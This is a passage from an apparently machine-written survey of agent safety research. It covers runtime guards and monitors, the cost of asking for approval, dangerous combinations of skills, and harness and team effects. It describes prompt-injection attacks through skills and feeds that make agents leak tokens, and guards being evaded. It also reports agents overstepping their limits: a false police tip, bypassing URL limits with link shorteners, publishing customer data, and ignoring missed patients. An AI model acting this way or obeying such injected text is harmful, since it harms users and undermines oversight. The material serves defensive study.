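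AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition. AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond. But Yuan and colleagues chose attacks based on known techniques, which its detection patterns also target. They acknowledge that new variants may evade detection, and AEGIS doesn't cover calls made outside the software it instruments.

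Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard more widely, with five models running in OpenClaw and six sets of attacks. Even without ClawGuard, each model resisted at least 92.8% of attacks planted in web pages and documents, which left little room for improvement. Attacks hidden in skill files were much more effective. The models resisted an average of 56.7% of these without ClawGuard and 86.7% with it. On MCPTox, which puts malicious instructions in tool descriptions, ClawGuard raised the average from 62.1% to 89.5%. Weaker models gained less protection against real suspicious skills, partly because ClawGuard relies on the agent's own model to inspect skills and draft the rules.

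All these tests involve an attacker. They show that a check can stop a forbidden call, which should also hold when the harm is accidental. They don't measure how often accidental harm would involve a forbidden call.

Where no fixed rule applies, monitoring requires judgement, and language models are the usual candidates. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guardrails, which are models or services built to detect unsafe content. The researchers collected records of agents completing multi-step tasks correctly, then used a program to introduce one fault at a chosen step and cut the record off there, before the tool would have run. Each model or guardrail had to judge the faulty step. The test covered twelve kinds of fault in four groups (prompt injection, privacy leaks, invented details and inconsistent tool descriptions), with about 90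 records of each kind.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on safe and unsafe records, is 50% for a guard that guesses between the two. The best results were:

| The guard's task | Best model | Unsafe records correct | Safe records correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, with no definitions | gpt-oss-120b | 53.5% | 65.2% | 59.3% |
| Safe or unsafe, with the risks defined | gpt-oss-120b | 68.9% | 56.7% | 62.8% |
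| Safe, or one of the four groups | Qwen3-14B | 83.2% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| Safe, or one of the twelve faults | Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 67.9% | 59.9% |

Many general models flagged nearly everything when asked for a simple verdict. GPT-5 mini, for instance, caught 86% of the unsafe records but passed only 17% of the safe ones. Several specialised guardrails instead missed most of the faults. A model's score correlated strongly with its ability to handle structured data (0.80) but hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks (0.05). Accuracy was higher on records with 15 or more steps than on shorter ones.

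The low scores are partly due to the benchmark. Some of its faults, such as a tool description that doesn't specify whether a value is a number or text, are sloppy engineering that a reasonable guard might let through. Most of the general models were also small or cheap. The improvement from 62.8% to 83.6% is more useful, because it suggests that a monitor works much better when it has to match an action to a named kind of danger, although this approach favours harms that someone has already thought of.

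### The cost in usefulness and interruptions

Strict checks also stop legitimate work. Zhao and colleagues measured this on ordinary tasks, first with every request for approval refused and then with up to three approvals allowed per task. A task that needed more than three counted as a failure. The figures show how much of the unguarded agent's performance remained:

| Kind of task | No approvals | Up to three approvals |
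|---|---|---|
| Operating-system tasks | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Web tasks | 78.5% | 91.7% |
| Fixing software bugs | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Average | 87.4% | 95.1% |

Without approvals, the agent lost about an eighth of its usefulness. Web tasks lost the most because they involve more outside pages and forms. ClawGuard also used about 5% more tokens.

Three approvals are a small burden when someone is waiting for the task to finish. But a default OpenClaw installation also runs its agent automatically every 30 minutes. If each of those 48 daily runs needed three approvals, the owner would get 144 requests a day, many of them at night, though most runs would presumably need fewer. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the burden over longer periods.

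Frequent requests for approval may also become useless, because people start granting them by habit. Meta says a design that follows its rule can still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. It also expects trouble with background jobs, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

Designers can respond by asking for approval less often and giving the owner useful information when they do ask. The prompt "Upload support bundle?" gives the owner no reason to refuse. A system that tracks labels could warn the owner when the bundle contains a file made from a private SSH key, and show no prompt otherwise. Meta is also looking into models that would handle some approvals. The TraceSafe results suggest that such a model would need a specific list of dangers, and even then it might miss a sixth of them.

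### Harm made of permitted steps

A monitor that examines one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence, so some systems assess the whole sequence. *SciTrace* (2026), which covers agents for scientific research, reports that its check on complete tool sequences caught 78.8% of the dangerous combinations that single-step monitors had missed. Liu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can return a correct answer after opening files it had no right to see, so checking only the final result is not enough.

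Looking at more steps doesn't help when the harm is in the content of a single permitted step. The agent MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh in a blog post, and blogging was part of its job. Zhao and colleagues describe six attacks that got past ClawGuard, none of which involved an obviously suspicious tool call. In one, a document skill contained an instruction, presented as company policy, to delete paragraphs mentioning terms such as "climate" or "diversity". In another, a skill for reviewing websites gave environmentally friendly sites a high score without examining them. Attackers wrote these instructions, but a soul file containing strong opinions could have much the same effect, and the agent would still be editing a document it had permission to edit.

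One answer is to treat publishing as a consequential action and have a person read each post first. That would probably have stopped the attack on Shambaugh if the operator had been willing to read the posts, but the operator said the purpose of the set-up was to avoid that kind of work.

### The false police tip

Some actions can't be undone by the time anyone notices them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). It claimed in the tip to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page described no suspect.

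Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police the following week. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. The police department's own spam filter had limited the harm. Anthropic had a transcript of the run all along, but it could not protect anyone until someone read it.

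Anthropic disclosed the tip in a 9 October report on several kinds of unintended action on real websites. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It is now removing or fixing training environments that rewarded such workarounds, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

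The police tip doesn't fit that explanation well. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms, and Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. A request for example tasks, a gap in the instructions and a live internet connection were enough to produce the tip, though none of them was malicious. A simple rule requiring approval before any form submission would have stopped it.

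Other cases in the report show how a limit can fail. Anthropic had restricted the length of the web addresses that some of its fetching tools would accept, partly to block injection attacks, but several models got around this with free link-shortening services. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page. The instruction depended on the model understanding the page correctly, and a block on the outgoing request would have prevented the submission even when the model misunderstood.

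Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. When the company tested its new tools for detecting and blocking such actions, they stopped every reported case. This is encouraging but expected, since the company already knew what those cases looked like. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government has begun requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents.

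## Does the harm come from the combination or from the model?

Suppose an agent publishes a private key after running the backup and debugging skills. Its owner could switch to a more careful model or remove one of the skills. If such leaks depend on the model's disposition, the main remedy is to train and choose better models, and warnings about pairs of skills mostly waste the owner's time. If they depend on the combination of skills, the danger remains even with a better model, and registries and owners should check or restrict what people install together.

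Two studies from June 2026 seem at first to contradict each other on this question. In one, harm was almost absent until the agent had two particular skills, while in the other, models complied with a harmful request most often when they had no skills.

### Harm that appears when two skills meet

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCR-Bench, which supplied most of the skill sets in Gandhi and colleagues' accuracy test. SCR-Bench runs agents in simulated environments and records what they change, so merely describing a harmful action doesn't count as causing harm.

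One part of the benchmark tests what the researchers call capability flow, using 150 pairs of skills. In each pair, one skill only looks things up, and the other can change something, such as access permissions, a device or a scheduled job. A run counts as harmful only if the agent changes the same target that the first skill found. The researchers ran every pair five times in each of five conditions, on nine models:

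| Condition | Average harm rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Discovery skill only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Action skill only | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Both skills, neutral wording | 33.6% | 0% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 91.5% (DeepSeek-V4) |
| Both skills, with an instruction to use both | 35.9% | 0.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 92.5% (DeepSeek-V4) |

Under neutral wording, the agent gets an ordinary task that doesn't tell it to chain the skills into anything harmful.

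The scoring rule nearly guarantees the low figures of about 1%, so the jump to 33.6% is less surprising than it looks. An agent with only the discovery skill has no skill for making the change, and an agent with only the action skill has not found a target. A single skill that can both find a target and change it would have been a more informative control. If agents caused just as much harm with that skill, the danger would come from having both capabilities, whether they were in one skill or two.

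The differences between models are harder to attribute to other causes, because the skills and wording were the same. MiniMax-M2.7 caused harm in 75.5% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 48.1%, GPT-5.4 in 4.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 1.3%. Set-level analysis does not account for these differences. Nöther and colleagues also found large differences between the models they tested, though no model came close to zero.

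Another part of SCR-Bench tests trust transfer. The agent can install a harmful skill, which in some trials a separate review skill has already endorsed. Across five models and 401 trials per model, the endorsement raised the average installation rate from 1.10% to 83.89%. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 100%, although it had completed no harmful chains in the neutral capability-flow test. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious, with an installation rate of 25% after endorsement. A model's caution about one kind of combination is evidently a poor predictor of its caution about another.

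This result is only partly about harmless components, because the skill the agent installs is itself harmful and a per-artifact scan might catch it. The agent's mistake is also understandable, since owners install review tools so that somebody will act on the reviews.

The remaining part, on authorization confusion, has 118 decisions about risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources. Ten models approved an average of 15.7% of the requests when the surrounding text was unrelated to the decision. They approved 27.0% when the text was related, and 34.0% when an advisory skill had also produced an assessment that sounded like authorization but wasn't.

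The 27.0% condition contains no path between skills, only a related description of the task. Most of the increase, 11.3 of 18.3 points, therefore appeared before one skill had told another anything. On a subset of 52 cases that met a stricter audit, the researchers also tried an upstream skill that reported plain findings:

| What the model saw | Risky requests approved |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 14.6% |
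| Related text, no path between skills | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from another skill | 18.4% |
| A stronger assessment from another skill | 39.6% |

A real connection between skills led to about half as many risky approvals as related text alone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the path between skills creates the danger. It fits better with the model being broadly sensitive to whatever text surrounds a decision, and that text could as easily come from a memory file or the owner's task description.

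### The same harmful request with different skills

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, used their tool SkillReact to look for risky pairs among real ClawHub skills, then tested whether models would act on some of them. For the test, they chose pairs whose combined capabilities are enough to download and run a program. They put the text of both skills into the model's instructions and directly asked it to download and run one.

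The Claude models had a working command line with no approval prompts, and the researchers counted the commands that each model issued, whether or not anything was actually downloaded. Six other models had no tools, so the researchers could only judge whether their text replies complied. Each model faced three pairs of skills, three times each:

| Model | Evidence | Complied fully | Went part of the way | Refused |
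|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Commands | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Commands | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Text | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | Text | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Text | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | Text | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| GLM-5.1 | Text | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Text | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Going part of the way meant asking for the download but not running the downloaded file. This difference matters because the file does nothing until something opens it.

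The researchers then kept the request fixed and changed the skills, using the six models without tools. With no skills in the instructions, the models complied in 17 of 18 trials. They complied in 11 with the risky pair, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 or 12 with either half of the risky pair. The risky pair was no more likely to produce compliance than the other skills tested. The extra text may have made the models slightly more cautious, but 18 trials from six models are weak evidence of this.

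Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine what an agent can do, while the model determines whether the agent does it. Their control supports the claim about the model better than the claim about skills. The Claude models could already download and run programs from the command line, so the skills gave them no new abilities. The other models could not act with or without skills. The experiment could therefore show whether a skill's text makes a model more willing to do harm, but not whether installing a skill creates an opportunity for harm. The control also left out the Claude models, and Wang and colleagues do not assume that its result would apply to Haiku.

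Each model's willingness to attempt harmful actions was not fixed either. In a separate set of trials, the researchers described pairs of capabilities in the abstract and varied both the harmful goal and the way of asking. Sonnet 4.6 attempted the harmful action in 10 of 27 trials, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 4 of 27. An owner who had chosen Sonnet because of its nine refusals would have been relying on how one request was worded.

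### Path risk

The studies conflict much less than they seem to, because their agents were given different tasks. Wang and colleagues named the harmful act, so the model only had to decide whether to comply, and their test measures willingness. In the neutral capability-flow test, nobody asks for harm. The agent has to find a target, carry it over to the other skill and act on it, so the test measures whether a harmful path arises during ordinary work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the same distinction and covers only harm that arises from benign inputs. The two measures can differ greatly for the same agent, as with CONTRA's, which refused most direct requests but did harm during innocent tasks.

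Xie and colleagues provide a formula that has room for both influences. For a path from one skill to another, the risk is

*r* = *a* × *q*,

where *a* is the probability that the agent takes the path in a given context, and *q* is the probability of harm once it has.

Take the backup and debugging skills, with invented numbers. Suppose that in one task out of ten the agent makes a backup and then a support bundle, and that 60% of those tasks end with a private key on a public page. The last column gives the chance of at least one leak in 50 tasks, treating the tasks as independent:

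| Set-up | *a* | *q* | Risk per task | At least one leak in 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 95% |
| A more careful model | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 26% |
| The two skills meet a tenth as often | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 26% |
| Backups go to a private folder | 0 | – | 0 | 0% |

Making the model ten times more careful reduces the risk exactly as much as making the path ten times rarer. With either change, the owner still has about a one-in-four chance of a leak over 50 tasks. Cutting the connection removes this risk, whatever the model.

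The combination and the model each affect both *a* and *q*. A model that opens skills readily will take more paths, which raises *a*, and a data filter in the debugging skill would lower *q* by reducing the harm at the end of a path. Xie and colleagues point out that an endorsement can raise both factors, by encouraging the agent to continue and by making it less careful at the end of the path.

They report only the product, but their capability-flow results allow a rough estimate of the factors. If telling the agent to use both skills guarantees that it finds the path and leaves *q* unchanged, the harm rate in that condition is *q*, and the neutral rate divided by *q* is *a*. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, *q* is 41.9% and *a* is 30.0/41.9, or about 72%. For DeepSeek-V4, *a* is about 99%. On this assumption, most models that end up causing harm find the path without help, and models differ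 mainly in what they do once they are on it. The assumption is shaky, though, because an explicit instruction may make a model suspicious. The instruction slightly lowered MiniMax-M2.7's harm rate.

The product also explains why nobody can say in general what share of the harm comes from the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical agents, uses a standard method that divides the variation in scores among the model, the software around it, the interaction between the two, and chance. The same method works on four capability-flow figures:

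| | Control | Both skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0% | 91.5% |

The four figures average 22.9%. DeepSeek-V4's row is 22.9 points above that average and Opus's row is 22.9 points below it. The columns differ from the average by the same amount, and the remaining interaction is also 22.9 points. The rows, the columns and the interaction therefore each account for exactly one third of the variation. *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction towards the surroundings, which would make the combination responsible for two thirds. Counting it towards the model would instead give the model two thirds. The data do not favour either choice, because harm occurred only when a careless model was combined with a dangerous pair.

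The number of skills matters too. If an agent has *N* possible paths with an average risk of *r̄*, Xie and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one causes harm as 1 − (1 − *r̄*)^*N*. Forty skills give 1,560 ordered pairs, so with an average risk of one in 10,000 per pair, the chance is about 14%. The formula treats the paths as independent, though Xie and colleagues do not claim that they are. The same model follows every path, so the risk is probably much lower than this with a careful model and much higher with a careless one.

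### The same model in different software

Another approach is to keep the same model and change the software around it, which researchers call a harness. The harness controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and whether anything checks its actions.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, took 50 requests for help in making chemical compounds more harmful. They put each request to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for legitimate research in chemistry and biology. They asked three times and counted a request as successful if any answer was harmful:

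| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

These requests are explicit, like the one Wang and colleagues used, so they measure willingness. GPT-5.2's willingness rose from 2% to between 20% and 72% in three of the five harnesses and barely changed in the other two. Measuring a model's willingness on its own therefore doesn't reliably predict its willingness inside an agent.

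The DrugAgent figures may exaggerate the practical danger. That harness cut GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, so some of its harmful-looking answers may be wrong, and language models, not chemists, judged the answers. The ChemToolAgent figures are harder to dismiss because that harness raised both harmful compliance and the science score.

Nobody knows which part of a harness is responsible. Lee and colleagues tried to find out by switching off tools or memory in two of the harnesses while an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote its requests based on the model's replies. The attacker's success rate changed by at most six points, whereas the harnesses and the bare model differed by 20 to 58 points. The parts also depend on one another, so removing one can break the rest.

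Researchers have found at least one plausible mechanism in coding agents. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in up to five harnesses on 212 programming tasks. Each task contained a harmful request or a planted trap, so the benchmark does not test combinations of harmless parts. A task counted as harmful if any of four runs caused verified damage. GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in the minimal harness Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex, although it performed equally well in both on harmless versions of the tasks.

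Codex tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request, but Mini-SWE-agent does not. In one Codex run, the owner asked Kimi-K3 to make internal support files available for download without a login. The model recognised that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously did not allow it to ask, and published the files. In another run with the same instructions, it decided that working autonomously did not mean ignoring safety, and stopped.

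The instruction to persist is reasonable, and most users of a coding agent want it. Like the bold lines in MJ Rathbun's soul file, it causes harm when a model is undecided. It doesn't explain every result, since Qwen3.8-Max caused less harm in Codex than in Claude Code.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models under more everyday conditions, serving customers of a simulated bank who were sometimes impatient but never malicious. One model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of itself reviewed each action, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its instructions. It ranked first of the four models in the first setup and last in the second. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% across all setups. However, the difference in harness effects between models narrowly missed the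 usual threshold for significance. Gringras, in a study of scaffolding that Huyut cites, attributed only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety to such software.

Huyut also found a failure that no harness fixed. The models often miscounted the days in a customer's 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, and got 67% to 71% of the withdrawal cases right in every harness. The reviewer did not help, probably because it made the same mistake. Checking combinations would be pointless here, and only a better model or an ordinary date calculator would solve the problem.

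The task can matter about as much as the model. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 leading models took an unauthorised action in 15.2% of runs on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. The rate varied 4.7-fold between models that completed similar shares of their tasks, and nearly as much between kinds of task, from an average of 8.4% when the instruction was clear to 38.8% when it was ambiguous.

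### The same model in a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) changed only how many agents shared the work. In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both on the test patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

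In some runs, a single agent built the whole program. In others, a project manager divided it into eight modules and gave each one to a different agent, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

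Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the fault and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or call it another agent's job.

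To check this explanation, the researchers compared runs in which the agents had behaved alike. The single agent's advantage, 24 points on average across the five models, fell to 4 points once they accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the comparison does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

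Each agent in such a team can do its own job properly. Keeping to an assigned module is normally good behaviour, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also cause harm. The experiment is therefore one of the clearest cases of harm where no single part is faulty, though the parts here are agents instead of skills.

Changing the instructions closed the gap without changing the model. The most reliable fix was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to edit any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

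The researchers repeated the experiment with a program that recommends news articles, where the most viewed articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing, discovery and repair explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, which was not statistically significant.

The two tasks also give opposite answers about where the variation in safety comes from:

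| Task | Explained by the model | Added by the team set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 5% | 16 points |
| News articles | 24% | 6 points |

Both rows cover the same models and the same six set-ups, so even a careful measurement of the model's share holds only for the task it was measured on. Much of the remaining variation is probably chance, but some must come from particular pairings of model and set-up. This calculation does not separate the two. All five models were from Anthropic, and a wider selection might have given the model a larger share.

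### What newer models change

Developers have since replaced many of the models in the June studies. *SlackBench* (2026) dates the release of Claude Opus 4.7 to April 2026, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.1, to August, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to September. *RiskReason* (2026) also lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as September releases. Nobody appears to have repeated SCR-Bench or SkillReact's tool-call trials on these newer models, so the 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4 come from models that many owners no longer run.

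The closest available evidence suggests that newer models cause harm less often, though the size of the improvement varies. In Claude Code, Feng and colleagues found harm on 52.8% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.9% with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released less than four months later. In Codex, moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the rate only from 70.4% to 63.6%. The choice of harness also affected the stronger models more. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, caused harm on at least 89% of tasks in every harness, which left little room for any harness to raise the rate.

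GPT-6 Luna, the newest model that Lee and colleagues tested, was only a partial improvement. None of the five scientific harnesses made it more compliant with direct requests. But when the automated attacker kept rewriting the requests, it succeeded 2% of the time against the bare model and between 8% and 30% of the time inside the harnesses.

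## How common are dangerous combinations, and how many alarms are false?

Owners will act on warnings about dangerous combinations only if the warnings are usually right. A set-level analysis that flags nearly every agent with a note-taking skill and a messaging skill doesn't help them, even if one of its flags is correct. Whether the analysis is worth running before installation therefore depends on how many of the sets people install are dangerous and how many of the safe ones it flags.

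Two measurements of public skills differ widely. One suggests that about 4% of pairs are dangerous, while the other found two dangerous pairs among more than a million. CONTRA's 75.1% is the share of skills for which a harmful configuration exists, not the share of owners who have one. Wu and colleagues found a mismatch in 80% of skills, but that figure covers skills taken singly. Neither figure helps to choose between the two measurements.

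### Counting pairs by capability

The higher figure comes from SkillReact, which Wang and colleagues ran on 1,520 skills from ClawHub. A program searched each skill's code and text for signs of eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, making outgoing network requests, accepting incoming ones, reading environment variables, starting programs, accessing credentials and collecting system information. The researchers also defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities.

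SkillReact flagged 869 skills on their own, because each already had a forbidden combination. The other 651 passed, and they form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of those pairs, or 22.25%, the two skills together had a forbidden combination. The last column below gives the results of a later human audit of 20 flags per pattern:

| Pattern | Capabilities required | Pairs flagged | Judged real, of 20 |
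|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, outgoing requests | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment, outgoing requests | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Credentials, outgoing requests | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Credentials, read files, outgoing requests | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | System information, outgoing requests | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
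| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Outgoing requests, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Credentials, outgoing requests, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Incoming requests, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The flagged pairs add up to 78,878 matches, since one pair can fit several patterns.

A skill that passed alone cannot both read files and make outgoing requests. The first row is therefore the number of skills that read files multiplied by the number that make outgoing requests. The published counts imply 159 and 212 such skills, and 159 × 212 = 33,708. So the 22% mostly reflects how common two ordinary capabilities are. The calculation does not check whether data from one skill would ever reach the other.

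The capability labels are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues compared them with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 skills, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged only 0.17 across the eight capabilities. It was 0.50 for outgoing requests, which affect the count most, but 0.03 for reading files, which affects it second most. One cause is that the program bases its labels on prose as well as code, so the phrase "no API keys needed" can result in a credential label.

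### From flags to real dangers

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 first judged each of the 200 sampled matches, and a human auditor who could see both verdicts made the final decision. A match counted as valid if the skills really had the capabilities and the risk was plausible. The auditor accepted 39 matches. When each pattern is weighted by its share of all matches, an estimated 18.2% of matches are valid, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

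That estimate depends heavily on the data exfiltration row, which supplies 43% of the matches. If the auditor had accepted four of its 20 samples instead of two, the overall figure would have been about 22.5%. The auditor also never overruled the two models in the 159 cases where they agreed. The models may have been right every time, but seeing their answers first may have influenced the auditor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a second auditor and a blind pass.

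The 18.2% is a share of matches, but an owner wants to know the share of pairs. Multiplying it by the 22.25% of pairs that SkillReact flagged gives 4.05% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600. This assumes that a flagged pair is as likely to be valid as a match is. Wang and colleagues justify it by supposing that a pair's matches are either all valid or all invalid.

Even then, the answer could be wrong, because one pair can match several patterns. A skill that reads both files and credentials, paired with one that makes outgoing requests, fits three. If that pair is dangerous, it adds three valid matches but only one dangerous pair, so the true share of pairs could be below 4%. At the other extreme, if every valid match belonged to a different pair, the estimated 14,356 valid matches would make 6.8% of pairs dangerous.

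### What an owner would see

Suppose an owner installs ten skills drawn at random from the 651 that passed when checked individually. These skills form 45 pairs. SkillReact would flag about ten pairs (45 × 0.2225), of which fewer than two would be real dangers (45 × 0.0405 = 1.8).

Giving one warning for the whole set would reduce the number of warnings, but it would hardly be more selective. The 651 clean skills include 159 readers and 212 senders, so more than 90% of ten-skill sets drawn from them contain at least one of each. Ten skills drawn from all 1,520 would include, on average, nearly six that SkillReact flags individually.

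Many real sets are smaller. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes 158 public software projects with skills, which had a median of two and a maximum of 28. Later in the year, Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTorrent*, counted 23,585 skill folders in 3,218 projects, or about seven each. If SkillReact's rates applied to sets of these sizes, the expected numbers would be:

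| Skills installed | Pairs | Pairs flagged | Really dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 21 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 45 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| 28 | 378 | 84 | 15 |

About four in five flags are false in every row, but the number of flags grows roughly with the square of the number of skills. An owner with two skills would rarely see a warning, while an owner with 28 would see so many that they would probably stop reading them.

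### Two traced paths in public repositories

Gandhi and colleagues got a far smaller number by tracing how data and instructions can pass from one skill to another. They used the 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories on which they had tested their single-skill scanner, treating each in turn as the one to install and all the others as already installed.

No owner has a machine like that. The test was in effect a search through about 1.26 million pairs, most of which probably nobody has ever installed together. Three outside analysts reviewed what the scanner reported. The researchers ended up with two dangerous combinations, both pairs, and built a working attack for each.

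The two skills in the first pair come from different developers' repositories. One searches records of past Claude Code sessions and returns them word for word, including any web content the agent fetched. The other posts messages to Slack. For the demonstration, the researchers stored a session in which the agent had fetched a GitHub issue containing a hidden instruction. The session also contained a private pricing decision and a fake billing key. An agent that later retrieved the session could obey the hidden instruction and send an unauthorised Slack message. This happened in 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 7 of 12 with GLM-5.

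Both skills in the second pair belong to one repository, hermes-agent. A feed monitor shows the agent new items from feeds the owner follows, and a diagnostic skill tests connections using a stored access token. An attacker publishes an item with a web address and an instruction to test it. If the agent complies, the diagnostic skill sends the token to the attacker. A fake token reached the test server in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5.

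These demonstrations are much stronger evidence than a plausible match between capabilities. But both attacks need text from a stranger, so they don't show that the pairs cause harm in ordinary use. The number of people who have installed both skills in either pair is also unknown.

### Why the counts are so far apart

If 4% of Gandhi and colleagues' 1.26 million pairs were dangerous, there would be about 51,000 dangerous pairs instead of two. Much of the gap arises because the methods count different things.

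SkillReact checks whether two skills together have certain capabilities. In an agent that doesn't isolate its skills, anything one skill reads can enter the context that another sends data from, so an auditor can fairly call a leak plausible. Gandhi and colleagues required quoted evidence for the whole path, and many pairs with the capabilities SkillReact checks for will not meet that standard.

The methods also cover mostly different pairs. The diagnostic skill from hermes-agent uses a credential and makes outgoing requests, so SkillReact should flag it on its own and exclude all its pairs from the count. It should do the same with the debugging skill in the backup example, which reads recent files and uploads them. The 4% therefore excludes many of the skills most capable of completing a leak.

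ClawHub is also an open registry, whereas Gandhi and colleagues took their skills from repositories with at least 20,129 stars, which may get more scrutiny.

A third count, also on ClawHub, matches neither of the others because it uses a different definition. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2,500 most-downloaded skills and found 499 with at least one risky link. It then connected any two of those 499 that shared a type of risk, which produced 75,373 connections. Two skills that could each leak a secret are connected even if neither passes anything to the other. Under this rule, a type shared by 239 skills yields 28,441 connections, the number that Guo and colleagues report for one of their nine types. They do not report a human audit of the connections.

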